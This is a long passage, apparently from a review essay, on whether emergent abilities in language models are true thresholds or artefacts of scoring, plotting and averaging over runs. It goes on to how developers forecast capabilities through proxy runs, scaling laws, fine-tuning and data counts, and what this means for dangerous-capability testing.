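Scoring by exact match makes gains in per-token accuracy look steeper, and the effect grows with answer length. If a model gets each of ten tokens right with probability q, independently of the others, it scores q¹⁰, which is 0.1% at q = 0.5, 35% at q = 0.9 and 74% at q = 0.97. On a test with 200 questions, a model with q = 0.5 would most likely score zero.

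*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of scoring rule can make abilities seem to appear suddenly above a certain model size. The paper tests this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden improvement became smooth when the score counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

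The objection explains many cases, but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where the jumps survive a change of score. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer's team used to detect jumps, which divides the total improvement by the typical step between one model and the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the final step of 70 points. (The formula also ignores how much larger each model is than the last, so it can't distinguish a jump from a wide gap between models.)

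*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked three scores on two multiple-choice exams during training: accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the squared error of the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models at five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat. The probability of the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing varied between seeds, and some of the small models never learned the task. The researchers then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads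 from the checkpoint after the rise into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rise reflects a real change inside the model.

Plotting probability can also make steady improvement look sudden, though. If the penalty on a token falls steadily from 10 bits to 0, the token's probability rises from 0.1% to 3% in the first half and from 3% to 100% in the second. Loss avoids this problem, and Baherwani's team also found sudden drops in loss when they trained small transformers on artificial tasks. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped sharply when the model learned which inputs determined an output bit.

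The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported transitions but not others. The review treats it as an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

The biography experiments hold up well against the scoring objection. Loss can fall while accuracy stays at chance, but Gu and colleagues also plotted validation loss and report the same transition there.

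Comparing attributes also helps show how much of the rise comes from exact matching. In the runs with about 400 exposures per person, accuracy on birth dates rose from 17% at a share of 0.4 to 80% at 0.8, while accuracy on the other four attributes rose from 41–51% to 88–90%. A birth date counts as correct only if the model gets all three parts right. If the parts were independent, the model would get each part right 55% of the time at the lower share and 93% at the higher one, roughly in line with the other attributes. Exact matching does steepen the curve for dates, by about as much as Schaeffer's formula predicts, but it doesn't explain most of the rise in the other attributes.

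### Wide gaps and logarithmic axes

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition as a well-known example of a sudden ability. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, the curve steepens, because accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling between the first two models and by 19 between the last two. On a linear axis it flattens, because accuracy rises by 1 point per added billion parameters and then by only 0.4. Three scores are too few to tell how accuracy changes between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

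Plotting the synthetic share on a logarithmic axis can make a steady rise in accuracy look like a threshold. If accuracy were always twice the share, shares of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% would give accuracies of 0.02%, 0.2%, 2% and 20%. On a logarithmic share axis, this linear relationship would look flat at first and then turn sharply upward. A linear axis can instead hide a real threshold, because on a plot from 0 to 50%, a threshold at 0.1% is almost indistinguishable from zero.

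Stretching the axis smoothly changes how steep a curve looks, but it can't add or remove a jump or kink at a positive share. The 70M biography sweep used a linear axis and evenly spaced shares, so the axis didn't create the flat stretch in its curve.

### Averages over runs

Averaging can hide a jump, as in Dong's experiment, where single runs near the critical concentration either learned to copy repeated tokens or failed.

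*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment with far more random seeds than usual. The researchers trained 200 small transformers at each of a series of model sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average result and the proportion of successful runs changed much more gradually.

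They also ran a share sweep. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture:

- At a 5% share of exam questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers.
- At 10%, one group was still near zero, while the other scored 25% or more.
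- Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so this threshold mainly marks where the model learns to answer in the right format. It is still a threshold in the share of task data, and a researcher with one run per share could have placed it above or below 10%, depending on the seed. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same split between seeds at much lower shares.

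At 10%, the loss on exam questions was also split (p < 0.001 in a test for more than one peak), so scoring doesn't explain the two groups. The runs' training loss, however, formed a single smooth peak.

In the biography runs, by contrast, the 7.3% average at a share of 0.3 did not come from one lucky run. Gu and colleagues repeated the 70M sweep with three seeds, and the standard deviation between them was only 2.8 to 3.1 points at shares from 0.3 to 0.45. If two runs had stayed at chance, the third would have had to score about 21%, and the standard deviation would have been around 10 points or more. With a standard deviation of 2.8, all three runs must have scored between about 3% and 11%, so each had learned some of the facts.

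Those accuracies are averages over 1.6 million facts, so the smooth rise could still consist of many small jumps, much as the magnetisation of a simple model magnet changes continuously although each atom points either up or down. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports a similar pattern over training time. When examples were grouped by how their loss changed, some groups improved suddenly even though the overall loss fell smoothly.

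### Fitting the biography curve

The rise in the 70M biography sweep is too spread out to be a single jump. A jump hidden between two neighbouring shares could account for at most about a third of the total rise.

The table compares the measurements with three simple curves. The first is flat up to a kink at 0.274 and then follows a sloped straight line. The second is a logistic curve, a symmetric S-curve, that passes through the results at 0.35 and 0.45 and eventually reaches 100%. The third is a lopsided S-curve with a very flat start.

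| Share | Measured | Kink and ramp | Symmetric S-curve | Lopsided S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 8.5% | 16.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 25.1% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 59.0% |

The symmetric S-curve fails badly at low shares, where it predicts accuracy well above chance. The kink fits well, which agrees with the capacity theory. But the lopsided curve fits nearly as well, and it has no kink at all. Its formula is

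accuracy = e^(−(0.384/r)⁴),

plus the chance rate on the facts the model hasn't learned. No theory suggests this formula, and its two constants come from the data, so its good fit isn't evidence that it is correct. It does show that eight shares, 0.05 apart, can't distinguish a kink from a smooth curve with a flat start. The 0.8% at a share of 0.25 even slightly favours a rounded corner, since all the seeds gave almost exactly the same result there.

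### What a physicist would ask for

In physics, strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. A small magnet loses its magnetisation over a range of temperatures. The range narrows as the magnet gets bigger, and the change happens at a single temperature only in the limit of infinite size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same standard to neural networks, counting a steep curve as a phase transition only if it sharpens in some limit. Measurements at a single size can't show whether a curve sharpens in this way.

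Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran such a test on modular addition, a task where models memorise first and generalise later. They kept the transformer fixed and used the modulus p as the system's size, since a larger p means a larger addition table. They varied the fraction of the table in the training set, and trained 50 seeds for each of 13 moduli and 10 fractions.

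They also needed an order parameter, a quantity that measures how far a system has changed from one state to the other, as magnetisation does for a magnet. They took the model's internal representations of held-out problems and calculated the logarithm of the ratio between the variance along the five strongest directions and the variance along all the others. This value grows as the representations become concentrated in a few directions.

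The rise in this measure became sharper as p increased. Next, they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the measure and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over seeds. At a real transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39 in the first set of runs and near 0.42 in a second set with larger moduli and more closely spaced fractions. The variation between seeds should also peak near the transition, and the peak should keep growing with size. A curve that grows without limit fitted the peaks much better than one that levels off.

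These results are good evidence of sharpening, but Bi's team couldn't determine whether the transition is a jump or continuous. U becomes strongly negative when m is low in most runs and high in a few. For example, U is about −2.3 if m is 1 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest. U fell below zero for the two largest moduli, which suggests a jump, but the individual runs didn't form two separate groups. All runs also ended at 40,000 steps. In earlier grokking experiments, the fraction of the table a model needed depended somewhat on training time, so the step limit could account for part of the boundary.

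No one has tested as thoroughly whether jumps along a mixture share sharpen with model size, but the biography experiments offer a partial test. The 410M model with its full dataset is roughly a scaled-up version of the 70M model with 320,000 people. When the researchers trained the 410M model on subsets of its data, an 11% increase in the number of people reduced the proportion of facts it learned from 71% to 2%. The 70M model needed an increase of more than 60% in the mixture share to go from learning about 2% of the facts to 58%.

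Accuracy looks like it rises considerably more sharply in the larger model, but the comparison covers only two model sizes and uses different horizontal axes. Some of the difference could also be luck if single runs of the larger model either succeed or fail near the threshold.

In a transition like that of iron at its Curie temperature, the order parameter of an infinite system is exactly zero on one side. The obvious counterpart for the biographies is accuracy above chance. In the 64-billion-token run at a share of 0.2, the 70M model scored 0.51%, compared with 0.44% for guessing, a difference of about 1,100 of the 1.6 million facts. That is close enough to zero to be consistent with a transition, but it doesn't prove one, since the lopsided curve is also practically zero there. For this to be a transition, the difference would have to shrink in larger systems.

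Lubana and colleagues describe a clearer candidate for a phase transition in their percolation theory. The size of the largest connected cluster in a graph is practically zero until the graph reaches a critical density. They showed this transition in simulated graphs, but in their transformers they measured accuracy and probabilities, not cluster size. The evidence that the models undergo the same transition is indirect and comes mostly from how the delay grows with the number of properties.

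Jumps typically show hysteresis, meaning that over a range of temperatures the state depends on whether the material is warming or cooling. Pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point if it cools carefully, but ice doesn't melt until it warms to its melting point. The kink in iron at its Curie temperature doesn't need to show hysteresis, so a lack of hysteresis would count against a jump but not against a kink.

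Some neural networks do show hysteresis. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes small networks trained with a penalty on large parameters. Above a certain penalty, the networks collapse to a useless solution. When the researchers gradually raised the penalty in one network, it collapsed at a different value than new networks trained separately at each penalty. Near the transition, only some of the new networks collapsed.

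*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) claims hysteresis in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 did better on logic than those trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The difference was consistent over five seeds (p = 0.032 in one test and 0.0625 in another). But the second group trained for twice as many steps, which could have caused the difference. A comparison with 400 steps at 0.01 would have been more convincing.

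No published experiment appears to have looked for hysteresis in accuracy as the mixture share changes. The closest is probably the grokking experiment in which a network learned a general rule, then lost it after further training on too little data. The network's final state seemed to depend more on the current amount of data than on its earlier training.

Some researchers require more than a sharp curve before they call an ability emergent. Lubana's team requires several tasks to improve suddenly at once because the model has learned a regularity that the tasks share. Krakauer and colleagues require a new, more compact form of organisation inside the model, and argue that a jump in accuracy doesn't show this. The biographies are a bad candidate by either definition because their facts are random, so there is no shared rule to discover. The slope problems would be a better test, but no one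 has reported how the models' internal mechanisms differ below and above that threshold.

### A sweep that could settle the question

A better experiment could start from the 70M model and its 320,000 biographies. After a coarse sweep to locate the threshold, the researchers would train models at shares from 0.24 to 0.34 in steps of 0.01, with eight seeds at each. They would record accuracy above chance and the loss on the attribute values, and plot every run separately. The kink and the lopsided S-curve differ most clearly just below the apparent threshold. At a share of 0.27, the expected accuracy is 0.4% under the kink and 2.1% under the S-curve.

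Running eight seeds at each share of synthetic data is a compromise. If one run in five succeeds at a given share, eight runs have an 83% chance of including at least one success. If any share produces both successes and failures, the researchers should add several dozen more seeds there.

To test for sharpening, researchers would repeat the sweep with a model half the size, half as many people in the data and half as many training tokens, and again with a quarter of each. This keeps the number of exposures per person the same at each share, and the fraction of the model filled by facts the same at each size. Under the capacity theory, that fraction determines the relative width of the ramp, so a kink should keep a ramp of about the same width while its corner becomes sharper as size increases. The threshold may move, so each size needs its own coarse sweep, and the researchers should plot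 accuracy against the share divided by the threshold.

Gu and colleagues needed 256 GPU-hours to train a 410M model on 32 billion tokens. If GPU time is proportional to model size times tokens, the three fine sweeps, 264 runs in total, would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, about the same as 20 runs of the 410M model.

Two smaller additions would test other explanations. If training time is the limit, doubling it at every share should make the rise start at still lower shares. To test for hysteresis, the researchers would continue training the 0.20 and 0.40 models at the same intermediate shares and check whether they reach the same accuracy. Both would have to train until their accuracy stops changing, because slow forgetting can look like hysteresis in a short run.

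| Measurement | Jump | Kink | Smooth S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs near the threshold | two separate groups | one group | one group |
| Accuracy just above the threshold | already high | close to chance, then rising in proportion to the extra share | no definite threshold |
| Larger models with proportionally more people | the whole rise narrows | the corner sharpens, but the ramp remains | the shape stays the same |
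| Approach from higher and lower shares | different results over a range of shares | same result | same result |

For a reasoning task, the researchers would vary only the problems, use new ones throughout, and score intermediate steps as well as final answers. The number of rules would then be a natural replacement for the number of people as a measure of the system's size.

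## Predicting when a capability will appear

Repeating a share sweep on their largest models is too expensive for developers, so they use proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for a large one. A threshold makes proxy runs hard to interpret. With 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, the 410M model scored 0.39%, 0.42% and 0.45% at shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all close to the 0.44% expected from guessing. A straight line through those scores predicts 0.48% at a share of 0.4, but the model scored about 80%.

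A flat stretch can also lead developers to choose the wrong mixture. At a share of 0.3, that model learned nothing from the biographies, and they lowered its average score on standard tests by two points, so developers who ran only a small experiment would have reason to leave them out. At 0.2, the model learned the most when Gu and colleagues kept 720,000 biographies and discarded the rest. By their theory, though, a model twice as large could learn at least 1.6 million at the same share, so developers training it should keep all 1.28 million.

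### How often small runs pick the right data

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran the broadest test of proxy runs. They trained 1,050 models, in 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters, on 25 text collections. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the collection that did better with a small model also gave the 1B model a higher average on ten multiple-choice tests. With 150M models, it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

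Some tests were much easier to predict than others. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, researchers could identify the better data using small models that took 100,000 times less compute than a full 1B run. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the choice of data was clearly better than a coin toss only when it was based on partly trained copies of the 1B models themselves. For HellaSwag and two other tests, extra compute for the proxy runs made little difference up to a threshold and then steadily improved the choices.

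Studies that rank mixtures by loss are more encouraging. *Olmix* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.896 between 30M and 1B models trained on the same mixtures, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that when the shares of two sources were varied in steps of 20 percentage points, the ranking of the mixtures hardly changed between 83M and 1.6B parameters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data mostly affected small and large models similarly, even when the large model used 175 times as much compute, but that this agreement could break down when the small models were much smaller still.

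Harder comparisons between mixtures need larger proxy models. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), 70M-parameter models ranked 55 mixtures well by their loss on one kind of web text, but were substantially less accurate when the ranking had to be right for three different averages at once. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxy runs tend to be inaccurate for maths and code because the models get too little training.

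Rankings of data mixtures can correlate highly between small and large models even if an ability appears only above a threshold. The rankings reflect average performance, which one narrow ability hardly affects. Two mixtures could keep the same order from 30M to 1B parameters while the 1B model gains an ability that no 30M model has.

The result of a proxy run also depends on its settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which of two versions of a web corpus looked better. When they trained a 125M model with a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of the usual 0.0003, the resulting ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned 1B model. Very small updates mainly show which data lowers the loss fastest at first. They also keep the model close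 to its starting point, so this method is unlikely to reveal an ability that appears only after a long plateau.

Proxy runs also repeat small datasets less often, and *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that such differences are why the results of mixture experiments fail to carry over to larger scales. At a share of 10%, each of the 320,000 biographies would appear about three times in a proxy run of one billion tokens and about 300 times in a run of 100 billion, so the proxy run would be almost no help in predicting the larger run's results.

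### Scaling laws for loss and for tasks

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports that formulas fitted to models below 1B parameters could predict the best mixture for an 8B model. But accuracy varies. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives weighted R² values of 0.65 for German text and 0.73 for maths when predicting the largest model from smaller ones, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) reports that the R² of formulas designed for one model size and one training length fell to nearly zero when both varied.

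Loss is easier to predict than performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, showed no clear trend or rose suddenly. Results for the same task also differed between experiments. For example, performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another.

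The 39% is a strict count because it includes only tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation. Someone could still forecast performance on a task with an S-shaped curve once the rise had begun, but that doesn't help when every available model scores at chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about small models in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They found a usable scaling law for loss in models with as few as 4M parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. No law was visible when they tried four settings per model size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. Even then, predictions far beyond the sizes tested varied widely between independent samples of runs.

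Their method assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which they say holds only when the training data stays fixed. Varying the share of synthetic reasoning data changes the training data each time. A developer could therefore correctly predict the loss of a model trained on a new mixture and still be wrong about what the model can do.

### Extrapolating the threshold

If the threshold share follows a power law in model size, a forecaster can measure it in small models and extrapolate to larger ones. This requires several sweeps over the share, a dataset whose items are about equally common, and enough training to get past any plateau.

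For a tenfold increase in model size, the measured exponent of 1.152 gives a 14-fold drop in the threshold odds, while the predicted exponent of 1.283 gives a 19-fold drop. That difference is tolerable, but it grows with each further tenfold increase. The table starts from the 70M model's threshold of 0.27 for 320,000 biographies. It includes an exponent of 0.8 because the sweeps with the 70M and 410M models imply an even lower one.

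| Model size | Threshold share, exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1.152 | Exponent 1.283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 700M | 5.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 7B | 0.92% | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| 70B | 0.15% | 0.013% | 0.005% |

At 7B parameters, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of nine, and at 70B by a factor of 28. The theory's forecast was already wrong for a much smaller increase in model size, from 70M to 410M parameters.

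The 1B model offers another check, because the number of biographies a model can learn at a fixed share should grow with model size by the same exponent. At a share of 0.2, the 410M model's limit was between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies. Scaling that limit up with the two larger exponents gives about 2.0 to 2.5 million for the 1B model. As expected, the 1B model learned from 1.28 million biographies and failed with 2.56 million. However, any exponent from about 0.5 to 1.4 would have predicted the same result, and the 1B runs continued training an existing model on different web text.

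Gu and colleagues also fitted a power law to the number of training steps the 70M model needed at shares of 0.3 and above, then used it to predict the steps needed at lower shares. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted. At 0.2, it was still near chance when training stopped, at more than 1.9 times the predicted number.

Their fit to real facts did better, since it predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models, which they had left out of the fitting data. They used it to estimate the sizes of GPT-4 and three other OpenAI models.

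| Model | Estimated parameters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24B | 5B–118B |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61B | 12B–314B |
| GPT-4o | 226B | 39B–1,313B |
| GPT-4 | 514B | 80B–3,315B |

A model with 100 billion parameters would fall inside all four intervals. The largest size in GPT-4's interval is 41 times the smallest. With an exponent of 1.152, the estimate of how often a fact must appear for the model to know it varies by a factor of about 70 across that interval. The fit can show that larger models know rarer facts, but it can't predict whether a particular model will know a particular fact.

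### Watching a continuous signal

The probability a model gives to the correct answer can rise long before its accuracy does. Measuring this requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of correct answers, but no extra training.

Small models can predict which training data will work best on some tasks if they are scored by the probability they give the correct answer. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' accuracy was useless for predicting which data would make a 1B model better at two programming tests, but using this probability instead led to the right choice about 80% of the time. On two maths tests, the same change made no difference. The small models could predict which data would raise the 1B model's probability of the correct answer on those tests, but not which data would make it solve more problems.

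Continuous signals don't help predict a capability when the model isn't learning. In the biography experiments, validation loss showed the same transition as accuracy, so watching the loss would have given a forecaster little or no extra warning.

Loss on ordinary text can be used to compare the training progress of models of different sizes. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models learned to resume an earlier sequence after fewer examples, but models of every size did so at about the same loss. Loss can therefore indicate when a larger model will gain an ability, but only if the ability has already been seen in a smaller model, because the critical loss for a new ability is unknown. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that loss on generic text is a poor guide to task performance when models are trained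 on different corpora.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used attention inside small transformers to predict when they would learn to copy from an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence. Copying builds on attention to the previous token, which models develop first. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seeds, this attention passed a set level a median of 975 steps before the model could copy. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

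Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training new models, so its predictions were real forecasts, unlike most results in this field. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear. The ability appeared inside that window in all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language.

In a language where attention to the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs in which Howe had made copying impossible to learn. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying. The fixed delay no longer held when Howe changed the learning rate or batch size, but the ability still tended to appear at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm.

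This approach needs a known mechanism, and the warning comes when the run is about 84% of the way to the ability. That may be early enough to pause a training run for testing, but it doesn't help a developer choose a mixture beforehand. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that works before training, using the batch size and context length. The formula gives one answer for each configuration, so it can't predict differences between seeds.

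### Fine-tuning to bring the threshold closer

A model that can't do a task when given a few examples in its prompt may be able to do it after fine-tuning on several hundred. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to forecast when larger models would be able to do a task without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3B model on different amounts of task data. With more data, accuracy began to rise at weaker checkpoints.

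They describe performance as flat down to a critical pretraining loss E, then rising in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, A is the slope and B is the score before the rise. With D fine-tuning examples, the critical loss follows

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C.

The method fits k, a and C to the fine-tuned models, then reduces D to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which a model starts succeeding without fine-tuning.

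The researchers tested this on four benchmarks where the 3B model was at or near chance and the 7B and 13B models had begun to improve. All four predictions came within 0.1 nats of the true critical loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By leaving out the later 3B checkpoints, they measured how early a forecast could succeed:

| Benchmark | Compute at the start of the rise, relative to the models used for the forecast |
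|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The larger models already existed, and the researchers compared several versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks, so these were not forecasts in the strict sense. The predictions also cover only a small increase in scale. If a developer divides extra compute evenly between model size and data, four times the compute gives a model only twice as large. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's predictions over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, which were for tasks where models had already begun to improve.

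They made one forecast about a model that didn't exist, using APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The 70B LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of its problems. They predicted that a version trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325B parameters, with an interval from 250B to 500B. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large, so the forecast remains untested. A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous here because the predicted gap between 70B and 325B was only 0.15 nats. An error of 0.1 nats would put the required size off by a factor of nearly three.

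The method can also compare training data. Using only 3B models, the researchers correctly predicted that OpenLLaMA V2 would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than V1, which was trained on different text. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to forecasting a mixture's effect in this way, but it covers only one pair of models. A direct test would be to fine-tune models trained with several shares of synthetic reasoning data, all below a known threshold, and predict where the threshold lies.

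Such a fine-tuning test would be of little use for invented biographies if the fine-tuning data contained the tested facts, since fine-tuning would teach them. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that it also may not work for abilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent. And a model may lack the basis that later training needs, as the models that had seen too few school problems did.

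### Counting examples in the training data

If a model needs a certain amount of practice to acquire an ability, a forecaster could count the relevant examples in the corpus before training. The forecaster would need the full corpus and a threshold from earlier models. Chan and colleagues show that such counting is possible for names, including variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". OLMo-2's corpus contains 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg.

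The biography threshold gives a rough estimate of how many times a single fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. For a 7B model trained on 10 trillion tokens, extrapolating from the 70M model gives a required count of about 300 with an exponent of 1.283, 600 with 1.152 and 2,900 with 0.8. The model should be unable to learn a fact that appears 100 times and able to learn one that appears 10,000 times, but the forecast for 1,000 appearances depends on the exponent. Individual facts can deviate from these forecasts even when their counts fall outside the range of 300 to 2,900.

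Counting training examples is harder for reasoning because it isn't clear which text gives the model practice. OLMo-2's training data contained none of the synthetic country comparisons, yet the 13B and 32B models learned to compare countries by area. A forecaster who searched for those sentences would have found none and wrongly predicted that the models would fail. Searching for every sentence about area or size would find a lot of text, but the forecaster wouldn't know how much each sentence helps.

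Chan and colleagues argue that small synthetic experiments can predict how larger models learn, since their small models and OLMo-2 went through the same rules in the same order. But the order doesn't show when each rule will appear. Nothing in the small runs indicated that the correct rule would appear in the 13B model and not in the 7B one.

### What a failed test means for dangerous abilities

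Developers and governments test models for abilities such as writing malicious software or helping to make biological weapons. Snell and colleagues argue that policymakers need time to prepare for such abilities, and that without forecasts they can only speculate about when these will appear. Because accuracy can jump at a threshold, a model that fails a test at one size, with one mixture and after one amount of training may pass if any of these changes.

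Small changes to the training data can matter near a threshold. Removing a tenth of the biographies was enough for the 410M model to learn most of the rest. A developer who adds a specialised dataset, removes duplicates or rewrites documents in a shorter form could cross a threshold without making the model larger.

Whether a capability appears also depends on chance. In the number-sequence task of Baherwani and colleagues, all ten seeds succeeded at 160M and 410M parameters, but some failed at smaller sizes. If one run near a threshold fails, another with the same settings but a different seed may therefore succeed.

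A negative result is more informative if testers fine-tune the model on the task first, measure the probability it gives to correct answers, and allow many attempts. A model that still fails is probably further from the ability than one that fails an ordinary test. Testers should repeat the tests whenever the mixture changes substantially, not only when the model gets larger. They should also report the share and number of relevant tokens, since model size alone doesn't show how close the model was to a threshold.

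Thresholds are arguably already predictable enough to be useful. Gu and colleagues found a regular relationship between model size and how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it, Snell's method worked on all four benchmarks, and the forecasts Howe made in advance held up. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a predictor, trained on records of past experiments, that reached an R² above 0.95. However, it was tested on ordinary splits of existing results, which are easier to predict than the results of the next generation of models.

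A rough forecast can also be enough to decide when to test. If the plausible thresholds for a 7B model run from 0.1% to 0.9%, a developer who plans a share of 5% should expect the ability, and one who plans 0.5% should test often during training. Using the forecast to skip a test is riskier. At a share of 0.05%, all three exponents in the table predict failure, but they were measured on invented biographies. For a dangerous ability, a developer may not know how much practice the ordinary text already provides, and fine-tuning after release could add more.
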